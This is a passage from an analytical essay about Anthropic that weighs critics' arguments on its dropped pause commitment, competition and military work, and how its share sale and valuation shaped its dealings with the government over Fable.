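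The critics have strong evidence on the pause commitment, because Anthropic itself gave competition as a reason for dropping it. Amodei's list is a fair response to the suggestion that the company never makes sacrifices for its principles, but not to the charge that it speeds up the race by taking part. Competition also explains much of the turn to military work, but not why Fable went offline, since no rival could have caused that.

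Commercial pressure can also make government pressure more effective. Anthropic's coming share sale gave it a reason to settle quickly over Fable in June, and Kahn warned that month that continued hostility from Washington could make the shares harder to sell. Anthropic has since completed the sale. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November. Anthropic no longer has a coming listing to protect in disputes with the government, but OpenAI probably still does.
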